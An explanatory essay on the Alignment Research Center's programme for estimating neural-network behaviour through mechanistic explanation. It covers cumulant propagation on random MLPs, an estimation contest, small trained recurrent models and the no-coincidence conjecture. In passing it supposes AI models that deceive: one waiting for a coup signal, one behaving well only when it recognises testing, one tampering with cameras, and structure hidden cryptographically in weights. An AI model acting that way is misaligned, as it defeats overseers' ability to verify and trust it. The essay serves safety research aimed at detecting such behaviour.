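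He worries most about empirical regularities, which are facts a model has simply learned from its data, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". Part of the problem is how to divide the work of explaining among everything the model does, which he calls capacity allocation. As he understood the plan, the search for an explanation would be limited to a set percentage of the computation used for training. It would first explain whatever was easiest and most important according to its score. ARC hoped that, before reaching the limit, the search would explain every part of the model's behaviour that could hide deception. But a model contains countless regularities, and the search might use all its computation on irrelevant ones, such as the connection between falling apples and the Moon's orbit.

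The search could leave facts about the outside world unexplained and concentrate on the model's own thinking, but Matolcsi doubts that anyone could separate these cleanly. Some facts about the world matter for safety, such as those the model uses to estimate the chance of seeing a signal to start a coup. And a model's thinking, like human psychology, could contain many puzzles that the model can't explain, so a search limited to its thinking could still waste effort on them.

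Another response is to explain only what the model itself understands. Matolcsi suspects this idea treats the model too much like a person. At the time, ARC was studying small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and he thought it made no sense to ask what such a network understands.

ARC also considered using a catastrophe detector to set the search's priorities. The detector would be a weaker model that developers trust, and it could spend a long time investigating each action of a stronger model. Running it on every action would take too much computation, but researchers could treat both models as one system and search for an explanation of why the detector rarely finds a catastrophe. In principle, working backwards from the detector's answer would show which of the stronger model's computations matter. Matolcsi says ARC had no plan for doing this, and he didn't think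 the detector had brought ARC much closer to solving the problem.

ARC's 2026 plan leaves unstructured details to the estimator, so there is no need to rank every regularity inside the network. But the search then has to account for all the structure the network has learned. The ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi acknowledges that this looks more ambitious, but argues that it moves the difficulty to an earlier stage of the plan and makes the later stages more plausible.

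### Facts the model learned from data

The new plan still requires choosing which facts about the data to take as given, which the researcher accepts is a capacity allocation problem. ARC intends to solve this by training a separate description of the data, using the same flexible kinds of representation as other machine learning, and scoring it by how well it predicts various intermediate quantities. Since the model learned by reducing its loss, ARC expects that learning everything needed to predict the loss would capture at least everything the model could have learned about its environment.

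The proposal is coherent, but "at least" leaves open how long learning the description would take. It could take longer than training did if the description had to include much more than the model knows. ARC hasn't tested the idea, but the researcher says ARC could do so fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

It is also difficult to explain success that depends on outside tools. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that Python works. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation has to cover the web and human nature. While Matolcsi was at ARC, the answer was that the explanation should contain as much information as the model does. He never understood how to reconcile this with ARC's insistence on explaining the model's actual success, not just why the model predicts that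 it will succeed.

The 2026 reply is that the explanation would contain learned facts about the environment, such as "When I type a mathematical expression into the calculator, I get an accurate result." ARC would take those facts as given and derive the model's success from them. This clarifies what ARC is trying to explain, but the estimate could be wrong if the calculator behaved differently after training, no matter how well ARC had explained the network.

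Matolcsi is also concerned about explanations that rely on somebody's goals. We expect to find food in a shop because competent people have the job of stocking the shelves, and we don't need to know how they do it. If a model deals with people or other AI systems, an explanation of it will need steps like this. But a competent AI whose goal is to make the cameras show a diamond might protect the diamond or tamper with the cameras, and an explanation based only on its goal and competence fits either case. He didn't know how much of this reasoning ARC could safely allow.

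The ARC researcher agrees that the problem is real when an AI builds another AI or hands work to it. ARC holds that even an aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds, and says it would offer automated researchers the same techniques it offers human ones. This limits what ARC promises but provides no rule for when an explanation may rely on someone's goals.

### When the explaining has to start

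Building an explanation during training also means starting with pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. This stage probably takes most of the computation, and developers train the model for particular tasks only afterwards. ARC therefore has to begin by explaining why the model predicts text well, and this explanation must be general enough that a little more work can extend it to any later behaviour. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, since the model's own abilities carry over in the same way, but he finds it daunting.

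Matolcsi also raises the problem of models that have already been trained. A company might tell ARC that it now only does further training on a base model from 2024. ARC would then have missed the stage when most of the structure formed. Matolcsi thought ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model, so the extra cost would include a new training run as well as the explanation. The 2026 reply explains why π doesn't have to target a specific behaviour, but it doesn't address already trained models.

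Another ARC researcher defended the work on different grounds. He thought the best argument for it was its intermediate goal of a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He thought such a framework would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this framework would have to deal with facts learned from data to work on a wide range of networks. After discussing it with others, the researcher largely agreed. The only possible application they could think of that avoided the problem was estimating how often a formally defined catastrophe occurs on formally defined inputs, and they didn't find it especially compelling. He still preferred to work out heuristic explanations first, because he expected this to make the problem of learned facts more concrete, but he thought ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

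Matolcsi described results that would change his mind. He would be impressed if ARC explained the networks that find the second-largest number, but he would want to know how specific the method was to that task. If one method could explain several networks that perform different algorithmic tasks, he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" and have some hope that the method could extend to networks trained on real data.

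## How general methods have performed on actual networks

ARC's best results do not meet the test Matolcsi set, because they concern untrained networks. ARC chose to study these first as part of a plan it compares to a proof by induction. It would first learn to estimate the behaviour of a network with random weights, and then learn to update the estimate after each step of training. Every network starts out random, so a method that could do both would apply to any trained network. So far ARC has done part of the first step.

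### Following a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies MLPs with L hidden layers and n units in every layer. The weights are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard initialization for ReLU networks, and the inputs are also Gaussian. An algorithm receives the weights of one network and has to estimate the average of each output over the inputs. Most theory about random networks instead averages over all possible weights, which doesn't help anyone who wants to know about a particular network.

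ARC first described its method, cumulant propagation, in 2022. The algorithm summarizes the distribution of activations with numbers called cumulants and carries them from layer to layer, instead of running inputs through the network. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, where a covariance measures how much two units rise and fall together. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution.

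Suppose a network small enough to work through by hand has one hidden layer and two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Unit A computes ReLU(3x1 + 4x2), unit B computes ReLU(6x1 − 8x2), and the output is A + B.

1. **Start with the inputs.** Their means are 0, their variances are 1 and their covariance is 0.
2. **Apply the weights.** The total inside A has mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The total inside B has variance 6² + 8² = 100 and standard deviation 10. Both totals are exactly Gaussian, because a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is Gaussian.
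3. **Apply the ReLU.** When a Gaussian total has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ. A therefore averages 1.995 and B averages 3.989.
4. **Add the results.** The average output is about 5.98.

This answer is exact, and we didn't run the network once. Averaging 10,000 random runs would typically miss it by about 0.06.

A second hidden layer makes approximation necessary. Its units add up A and B, so we need to know how A and B vary together. Before the ReLUs, their totals have a covariance of 3 × 6 − 4 × 8 = −14. To estimate the covariance after the ReLUs, the algorithm multiplies this by a half for each unit, the fraction of the time it is on, and gets −3.5. The true value is about −3.2. The algorithm also treats the totals in the second layer as Gaussian, although A and B can't be Gaussian because they are never negative. This approximation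 is bad for two units but good for hundreds, because a sum of many loosely related numbers is close to Gaussian.

The same shortcut doesn't work for a unit's own variance. It would give 25 × ½ × ½ = 6.25 for A, but the correct value is about 8.5. Errors in the covariance between different units matter less as a random network gets wider, but errors in the variances don't. ARC therefore calculates the variances separately, and makes a related correction when the highest order it tracks is odd. When ARC removed both corrections, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

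The algorithm can track cumulants up to a higher order, K, for more accuracy. The expected squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the network's width, so doubling the width halves the error for K = 1 and divides it by eight for K = 3. However, a higher K means tracking many more cumulants. In a layer of 256 units, a full table of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million entries. ARC found a more compact way to store these tables, which reduces the computation by a factor of about n when K is 3 or more.

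### Where it beats sampling

To reach a typical error of ε on a network of width n, sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² multiplications each, so its running time grows as n²/ε². The running time of ARC's best algorithm grows only as about n/ε². The proof of this bound holds for networks of a fixed depth as the width grows, provided that ε² is no larger than about 1/n². It also assumes that the nonlinearity is a polynomial, which ReLU isn't, although ARC believes that more work would extend the proof to ReLU.

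A result about very wide networks doesn't guarantee anything at a particular width, so ARC also ran experiments. It estimated the true averages from about 17 billion runs of each network and counted the arithmetic operations each method used. With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, ARC reports that its best algorithms beat sampling at operation counts spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy using less than 1/100 as many operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a factor of 1,000.

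ARC also compared cumulant propagation with quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, a stronger baseline that spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on plain sampling by a factor of between 1 and 10, much less than cumulant propagation did. The results were similar when ARC replaced ReLU with two other common nonlinearities.

But unlike sampling, the method gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC conjectures that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of layers and n is the width. For K = 3, doubling the number of layers would multiply this limit by eight unless the width also doubled. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, tracking fourth-order cumulants was already less efficient than sampling.

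The savings are also in operations rather than running time. ARC's algorithms often run slower than sampling, so nobody can yet use the code to get an answer a hundred times sooner. They spend most of their time on a small share of the operations, which ARC hasn't optimised. ARC's count also leaves out some redundant work that a better program would avoid.

### Rare events and mechanistic training

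Estimating the probability of a rare event is easy in the one-layer example. The total inside A has a standard deviation of 5, so a total above 15 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, which happens about 0.135% of the time. The inputs that cause this form a half-space, which is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. In deeper networks, the boundary bends and the totals are no longer exactly Gaussian, so small errors in the assumed shape can greatly change the estimated probability.

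ARC tested this on 205 random networks of width 256 by replacing the last ReLU with a test of whether its total exceeded 3. It allowed its algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than one in 5,695, or about one in 570,000. It remained better than the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695, after which it did little better than guessing zero.

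One alternative measured the mean and variance by sampling and assumed a Gaussian shape. Most of its error came from ignoring third- and higher-order cumulants, which supports ARC's claim that a more detailed account of the distribution helps most with rare events. However, the rare event here is a single unit in a random network crossing a threshold. Training might select for networks that don't show a dangerous behaviour in tests, but this network has undergone no such selection.

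The estimates also change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce them directly. ARC calls this mechanistic training. In a small demonstration, ARC trained a network with eight units per hidden layer to imitate a random network with 16. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs, and the algorithm estimated it without sampling inputs.

The smaller network learned, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. ARC suggests that its estimates may have become less reliable once the weights were no longer random. It also points out that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, whereas the mechanistic estimate has a consistent bias. That bias could be a serious problem if developers trained a model to lower its estimated risk of catastrophe, because gradient descent might find weights for which the estimate is too low.

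### A contest on deeper networks

ARC and AIcrowd set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better algorithms for random MLPs. The warm-up round opened in May 2026 with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

In June the contest moved to 32-layer networks (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). Contestants had four times as much computation as before, but still only about 1/15,000 of what the organisers had used to calculate the answers. The best methods in this phase tended to be variations of sampling (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

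*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) surveys the published entries. The contestant jamesrahenry compiled it with help from a language model. The gain from the organisers' third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the method also became unstable. The fourth-order version used up 122 gigabytes of memory. One contestant's explanation for the drop in gain was that an error in the estimated mean passes to the next layer at almost full size, so errors accumulate over 32 layers. Another team found that units close to their on-off threshold tend to switch together, which an algorithm that treats each unit separately can't represent.

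The successful samplers also used the structure of the networks. These ReLU networks have no bias terms, so doubling every input doubles every output. Contestants could therefore average over the input's length exactly and only had to choose its direction. Two teams independently chose the same fixed set of 66,048 directions. Another team identified units that were nearly always on or nearly always off, handled those with little computation, and used its samples for the rest. Its entry had the lowest raw error of those published.

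Cumulant propagation was useful in combination with sampling. Suppose a unit in the sixth layer has an average activation of 0.50 according to the calculation but 0.52 in the sample. The sample is probably a little unusual, so we can adjust its estimate of the output. One contestant reduced the variance of a sampling estimate by a factor of 2.39 this way. This is less ambitious than ARC's goal, but it suggests that a partial mechanistic account can be useful even if it performs worse than sampling when used alone.

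Progress is also easy to misjudge. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a team that spent most of its effort on an analytic method and, having misread a table, believed this method was beating sampling. The team's final sampling method did 2.2 times better than the organisers' sampling baseline with the same amount of computation.

The published entries may not represent the best ones, because the leaders published nothing and their errors were roughly a hundred times lower than the lowest published error. The leaders might have found an important new technique. But their accuracy was close to the precision of the organisers' reference answers, so some of their apparent advantage could have come from matching random errors in those answers. A rerun on unseen networks should help settle this, but its results were still pending in mid-August, according to jamesrahenry's update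 of the survey.

Phase 2 uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units. AIcrowd says it made them wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. The ratio of depth to width is now 1/64, the same as in the networks with 4 layers of 256 units on which ARC's algorithm did well. In Phase 1, which used 32 layers of 256 units, the ratio was eight times higher. Good results in Phase 2 would therefore confirm that the method improves with width, but wouldn't show that anyone had solved the problem of depth.

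Entries close on 17 October 2026. In *Everything we tried*, the one-person team 504aldo describes an entry that tracks third-order cumulants and uses about a quarter of the permitted computation. It ranked around tenth at the time, much better than cumulant methods seem to have done in Phase 1, though the team didn't expect to catch the leaders.

### Explaining ten trained weights

ARC's AlgZoo provides a harder test, even though its largest model has only 1,408 parameters, because training chose the weights. ARC has worked longest on the models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These recurrent networks read one number at a time and update a memory:

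new memory = ReLU(W × old memory + v × next number)

W is a table of weights and v is a list of weights. After the last number, another table of weights turns the memory into a score for each position, and the model's answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest of the three models ARC describes has a memory of two units, reads two numbers and has ten parameters. It has to pick the position of the second-largest number, which here is the smaller of the two. After studying the model, ARC wrote an ideal version by hand. After reading x0, the two units of the ideal version hold ReLU(x0) and ReLU(−x0), so the first minus the second is x0. After reading x1, they hold ReLU(x1 − x0) and ReLU(x0 − x1). The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which is x1 − x0, and the score for the second position is x0 − x1. The first position therefore has the higher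 score exactly when x0 is smaller.

The trained model works in nearly the same way, but its weights aren't exact. The difference between its two scores is a0x0 − a1x1, where a0 and a1 are positive numbers that change from one linear region to another. In four of the six regions, ARC only had to check which of a0 and a1 was larger to know that the model is always right. The other two contain the pairs where x0 and x1 are equal, so the model is accurate there only if a0 and a1 are almost the same. In those regions, a0 and a1 agree to about one part in 2,048, so the model makes mistakes only when x0 and x1 are very close together, which happens for about one pair in 13,000.

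This estimate takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. The 40 bits of surprise come from checking the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits), comparing the coefficients in four regions (4 bits), and finding that the coefficients are almost equal in the other two (about 22 bits).

### Why checking regions stops working

Checking every region is brute force, so in deeper models it runs into the same exponential growth that limits solvers. A model with 16 units that reads ten numbers applies 160 ReLUs, which allows up to 2^160 (about 10^48) patterns of on and off units. Even a tiny fraction of these would be too many to check. The model's 432 weights take up about 14,000 bits at 32 bits each. An explanation that used one bit per region would be longer than that after 14,000 regions, so it wouldn't count as full understanding. Checking every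 region would also take far longer than sampling to give a useful estimate.

ARC needed a different approach even for its next model, which has four units and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC noticed approximate symmetries between regions, which let it reuse a calculation about one region for others. It produced two estimates that exploit different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. They were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this model but is less sure than it was about the smaller one. The analysis also let ARC build a model by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

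These are good explanations, but people found them by noticing the sign patterns and symmetries rather than by applying a general method, much as researchers did with the card-shuffling networks. The results show that mechanistic estimates can compete with sampling on trained networks, but they don't show that the search for such estimates can be automated.

### The model with 432 parameters

The third model has 16 units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Despite substantial effort, ARC understood only part of it.

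Two of its units together track the largest number so far. Unit 2 holds the largest number as of the previous step, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. If the largest number was 5 and the latest is 7, the units hold 5 and 2. At the next step, unit 2 adds these to get 7, and unit 4 compares the next number with 7.

Three more units build on this pair. Each holds the difference between the latest number and the largest of some set of numbers. For unit 7, the set contains every number so far, while units 6 and 1 each leave out one recent number. Leaving a number out helps find the second-largest, because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. In the list 4, 9, 6, the maximum stays 9 without the 4 or the 6, but becomes 6 without the 9.

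ARC used this idea to build a model by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the hand-built model needs 22 units, and the trained one has 16. Most of the other 11 units in the trained model connect densely to one another, and ARC couldn't match them to units in its design. Its descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and their errors grow as the units get more complicated.

ARC would consider matching sampling on this model, or on most of the larger ones in AlgZoo, a major research breakthrough. It published the model in January 2026 as an open challenge, and several readers tried to interpret it. One commenter found that four of the units closely follow a combination of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared, but acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

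Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the model is always right if every input except the largest two is set to zero. He then worked out which units are on at each step in these simplified cases. Once the on-off pattern is known, all the later steps combine into a single linear calculation, which differs for each pair of positions of the largest and second-largest numbers.

This is an advance in understanding how the model usually succeeds. But if the model never fails when the other eight numbers are zero, those numbers must contribute to all its failures on ordinary lists, so an estimate of its 95.3% accuracy has to take them into account. Another commenter had told Keane that making such an estimate would require deducing the correlations from the weights, not just observing them, and Keane wasn't sure he had done exactly what ARC wanted.

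### Rare outputs in small language models

Language models are much larger than anything in AlgZoo, and researchers have estimated the probabilities of some of their rare outputs without explaining them. In 2024, Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method with plain sampling on models with up to four layers.

One kind, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for oversampling them. Suppose one input in a million produces the output. If we draw such inputs 10,000 times more often than they would naturally occur, 1,000 draws will contain about ten of them. We count each as 1/10,000 of a hit, which gives about 0.001 hits in 1,000 draws, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton found promising inputs using gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the model's scores.

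The other kind, activation extrapolation, uses ordinary inputs. One version measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score, fits a Gaussian distribution to these gaps, and uses it to estimate how often the target token would score highest. This estimate can be above zero even if the model never produces the token in the sample.

Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better of the two. Neither uses the model's internals in much depth. Importance sampling uses gradients that pass through the whole network, but only to choose inputs. The Gaussian version of extrapolation uses only the final scores. Importance sampling also depends on finding inputs that cause the behaviour, which may be impossible if the trigger is something a tester can't convincingly fake, such as evidence that the year is 2032.

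In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu improved the search further with a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate a probability of one in a million, for example, we could find a score that one input in ten reaches, then a higher score that one in ten of those inputs reaches, and so on. The probabilities from six such steps multiply to one in a million. They also introduced a new way to grade estimates, because an estimate that is too low can hide a real failure and one that is too high can waste an auditor's time. Unlike squared error, their grading rule works across probabilities of very different sizes.

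### From random weights to trained agents

Cumulant propagation starts by assuming that activations are close to Gaussian, then tracks the simplest departures from that assumption. Training can make particular higher-order departures much more important. For example, if a network raises an alarm only when three units fire together, its behaviour depends on a joint pattern that averages and covariances may not capture. Tracking every such pattern would take far too much computation, so ARC wants the advice to identify the ones that matter.

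One idea is for the advice to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn. The estimator would use this structure and treat the rest of the weights as random, as it does now. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that is hard to reverse. The useful structure would then be in the scrambled result, not in the weights themselves. In May 2026 ARC presented the extension to trained networks as further research, and in its announcement of the contest it acknowledged that good methods for trained networks are hard to design even for tiny models.

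Depth would be a bigger problem for agents. The Sokoban agent makes nine layer updates before each move, so a 50-move game involves 450 updates, plus the effects of each move on the board. To estimate how often the agent solves a level, a method would have to follow the distribution through all of these steps. Cumulant propagation already has trouble with 32 layers of random weights. The agent's inputs are also game levels rather than independent Gaussian numbers.

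Nobody can yet use ARC's general method to verify a trained agent. Its success on random networks still matters because it shows that deduction from the weights can beat sampling by a wide margin on networks too large to analyse by hand. The 432-parameter model is a problem for both sides of the disagreement over general and system-specific explanations. Neither ARC's algorithms nor the people who studied this model closely have yet managed to estimate its accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, even though those people had all its weights and fully understood its simple task.

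## Whether every regular behaviour has a short explanation

The 432-parameter model may have a good explanation that nobody has found yet, or it may have none much shorter than a list of everything it does. If some networks behave regularly for no reason that anyone could state briefly, a fully general method has to fail on them, and so would a person studying them by hand.

### Outrageous coincidences

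ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He asked why mathematicians believe things they can't prove, such as that every digit is equally common in π. His answer is the no-coincidence principle, the principle that when something in mathematics seems an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there should be an explanation that makes the extra 3s unsurprising.

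An explanation of a regularity doesn't have to be a proof. In a certain sense, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong, unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The principle also differs from expecting a pattern to continue. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, the principle would imply that there is a reason, but that reason might apply only to the first million digits. Similarly, an agent that behaves well in a million tests presumably does so for a reason, but the reason could be that it recognises when it is being tested.

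ARC applies the same thinking to neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random one, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in the trained network's structure explained it.

### Neyman's conjecture

A principle this vague is hard to argue about, so in 2023 ARC turned it into a mathematical statement about circuits. ARC researcher Eric Neyman published the statement in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

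The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so two different inputs never give the same output. A circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has the property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time, such that:

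1. For every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no π for which V accepts.

"Polynomial" means no more than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. ARC thinks advice roughly as long as the circuit would probably be enough.

To see how surprising the property is, take n = 20. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such outputs. The chance of getting none is

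(1 − 2^−20)^(2^40) ≈ e^(−2^20) ≈ 10^−455,000

ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so we wouldn't expect even one of them to have the property by chance. Hilton explained to a reader that ARC chose the property to be that unlikely.

Yet some circuits do have the property. One that flips every bit obviously has it, because it turns 20 final zeros into 20 final ones. According to the conjecture, every other circuit with the property also has it for a reason, which someone could write down briefly enough for V to check.

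V may accept some circuits that lack the property. A circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having the property, so V has to treat that structure as a possible reason for the property and accept. This is allowed because few random circuits have such structure.

ARC's first attempt asked whether circuits with a single output, like the eight-input circuit used to illustrate surprise accounting, always output 1. But many random circuits of the usual kinds always give the same output, so the property wasn't surprising. V could also have ignored the advice and tested a few random inputs, whereas finding an input that violates P by sampling would take about 2^n tries.

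### What a proof or a counterexample would change

One input is enough to show that a circuit lacks property P, but showing that it has the property may require ruling out every input as a counterexample. Solvers face the same imbalance when they try to prove that a network is safe.

To show that the problem is hard, Neyman takes any circuit that tests whether its input meets some condition and uses it to build a reversible circuit. The reversible circuit leaves its input unchanged when the condition is met and flips the last n bits when it isn't. An input ending in zeros therefore gives an output ending in zeros exactly when it meets the condition. So the reversible circuit has property P exactly when no input meets the condition, and short proofs that no input does don't seem to exist in general.

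If the second clause of the conjecture covered 100% of circuits without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this would mean that if short certificates can always show that something exists when it does, short certificates can also always show that it doesn't exist when it doesn't. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. Requiring only 99% is much easier to satisfy because V only has to detect structure that might produce the property. For example, V could accept any circuit with a very unusual mix of gates without analysing what the circuit does.

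A working V would be a kind of proof checker for heuristic explanations. A disproof of the conjecture might lead ARC to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change its research direction. A note at the start of *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for ARC's agenda.

Neither a proof nor a disproof is likely soon. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so a disproof would also prove that NP and coNP differ. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) points out that this would settle whether P equals NP, so a disproof should be very hard to find. ARC suspects that the conjecture is true but impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Researchers might still find a V that appears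 to work.

A proof of the conjecture would show that the advice π exists, but would not limit how long it takes to find. If π were 1,000 bits long, trying every candidate would mean running V up to 2^1,000 times. ARC's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle is a separate claim about the time needed to find π.

### Whether to believe it

There is little direct evidence. Neyman reports that ARC sampled small reversible circuits with the property, and that the reason was obvious from looking at each circuit. This is expected if the conjecture is true, but small circuits have little room for an obscure reason. ARC had earlier tried the idea on graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce. A version of the principle held there, but for a fairly uninteresting reason, so ARC moved on to circuits.

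Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. One reader objected that most mathematical facts have no reason behind them. For example, some simple programs stop after exactly 100 steps, and there may be no deeper reason why. Hilton replied that ARC doesn't expect a reason for facts like this, only for coincidences that turn up much more often than chance predicts. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck.

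That answers the example of the 100-step program, but not the reader's second objection. Any formal system has true statements whose shortest proofs are extremely long, and he expected the same to hold for any system of heuristic reasoning. If so, some outrageous coincidences would have reasons too long to serve as advice. ARC has no argument that rules this out, and its case rests on the intuition that mathematicians keep finding reasons when they look.

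### Random networks as a test case

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for networks that could replace them. A suitable network with random weights should behave like a random function, so that knowing its output on one input helps very little in predicting its output on another.

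They found that this depends on the nonlinearity σ that each unit applies. Take two inputs and let k be the correlation between the totals they produce inside a unit. With suitably scaled weights and a very wide network, the correlation at the next layer is

c(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²]

Here z is a Gaussian random variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and the a's describe the shape of σ. The first, a₀, is the average of σ(z). If it isn't zero, c(0) is positive, so even unrelated inputs become correlated.

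ReLU has an average output of about 0.4. Two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 reach 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, so a deep network eventually produces similar outputs for almost all inputs. Subtracting 0.4 from each ReLU's output makes the average zero, and a correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43, then 0.36, and continues towards 0. Correlations also shrink towards 0 with tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetrical about zero. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, under a standard approximation for wide networks, the outputs for inputs that are not multiples of one another become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and averages zero.

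They then propose a version of Neyman's conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The surprising property is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. They are agnostic about whether this version is true.

The statement as worded seems to need a small repair. A random output is all negative with probability 2^−n, so we would expect one among 2^n inputs. A random function would have no all-negative output about 37% of the time, which is not surprising, and V couldn't accept every network with this property while rejecting 99% of random networks. Asking about only half of the outputs would fix this. With 40 inputs and 20 of the outputs, the chance that no input makes all 20 negative is again about 10^−455,000.

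Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem covers a fixed set of inputs and shows only that the dependence between outputs shrinks as a power of the width. For random reversible circuits, other researchers have proved that it shrinks exponentially. Dunbar and Aaronson say that a neural network may need exponentially large width to match this. Their theorem also describes networks before training, so it provides a baseline for judging which behaviour is surprising, but it doesn't show that surprising behaviour in a trained network has an explanation.

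### Telling two mechanisms apart

A behaviour can have a short explanation and still be hard to verify, because verification also requires telling which mechanism produced it in a given case. For example, a camera may show people as safe because they are safe or because someone tampered with it. ARC calls the conjecture that we can efficiently find a program to distinguish such mechanisms "tractability of discrimination". Christiano would like it to hold for any two clearly different mechanisms. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether it does.

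His hardest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers, which composite numbers such as 561 can also pass. In both cases, n passes because p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n. This is trivial if n is prime, since p and n are then the same number. For 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, it is a coincidence that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

Such numbers, called Carmichael numbers, are rare. There are only 43 below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. But a search can favour them. If you ask a computer for a number above 3 that passes the test and is divisible by 3, every answer will be a Carmichael number. Christiano worries that a search for actions whose results look good could favour tampering in the same way.

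One of the stronger primality tests uses square roots. When n is prime, the only numbers below n whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. Dividing 2^560 by 561 leaves remainder 1, so we can halve the exponent. We get remainder 1 again for 2^280, but 67 for 2^140. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, the square of 67 leaves remainder 1, and 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 must be composite.

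Christiano's challenge is to derive a strong test automatically. A general program would receive the Fermat test, an explanation of why it usually passes, and some advice shorter than these, and would have to return a reliable randomised test. The advice might point to parts of the Fermat test to randomise. Nobody knows how to do this, and Christiano calls it a tall order because people had the Fermat test long before they found reliable alternatives in the 1970s.

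He knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked a known efficient test to tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. "Distinct mechanism" has no precise definition, so counterexamples are hard to recognise. Such a sweeping claim about all circuits would also be remarkable if true.

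If it is false, researchers who explain networks by hand have the same problem as ARC, because no efficient program would exist to identify which actions involve tampering, however well they understood the model. Christiano suggests some alternatives, such as making it harder to fool the cameras than to do the task, or showing that a model can't tamper competently without information that would give it away.

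### Worst cases and trained agents

Cryptography makes it possible to hide structure in a network so that nobody can efficiently find it in the finished weights. Whoever hid the structure could still describe it briefly, so this doesn't refute Neyman's conjecture, but it does mean that no efficient method can reliably find every explanation from the weights alone. ARC replies that its explainer would track training and record each structure as it forms, before anything could obscure it. That answer helps a developer who controls the whole training run, but not someone who receives only the finished network.

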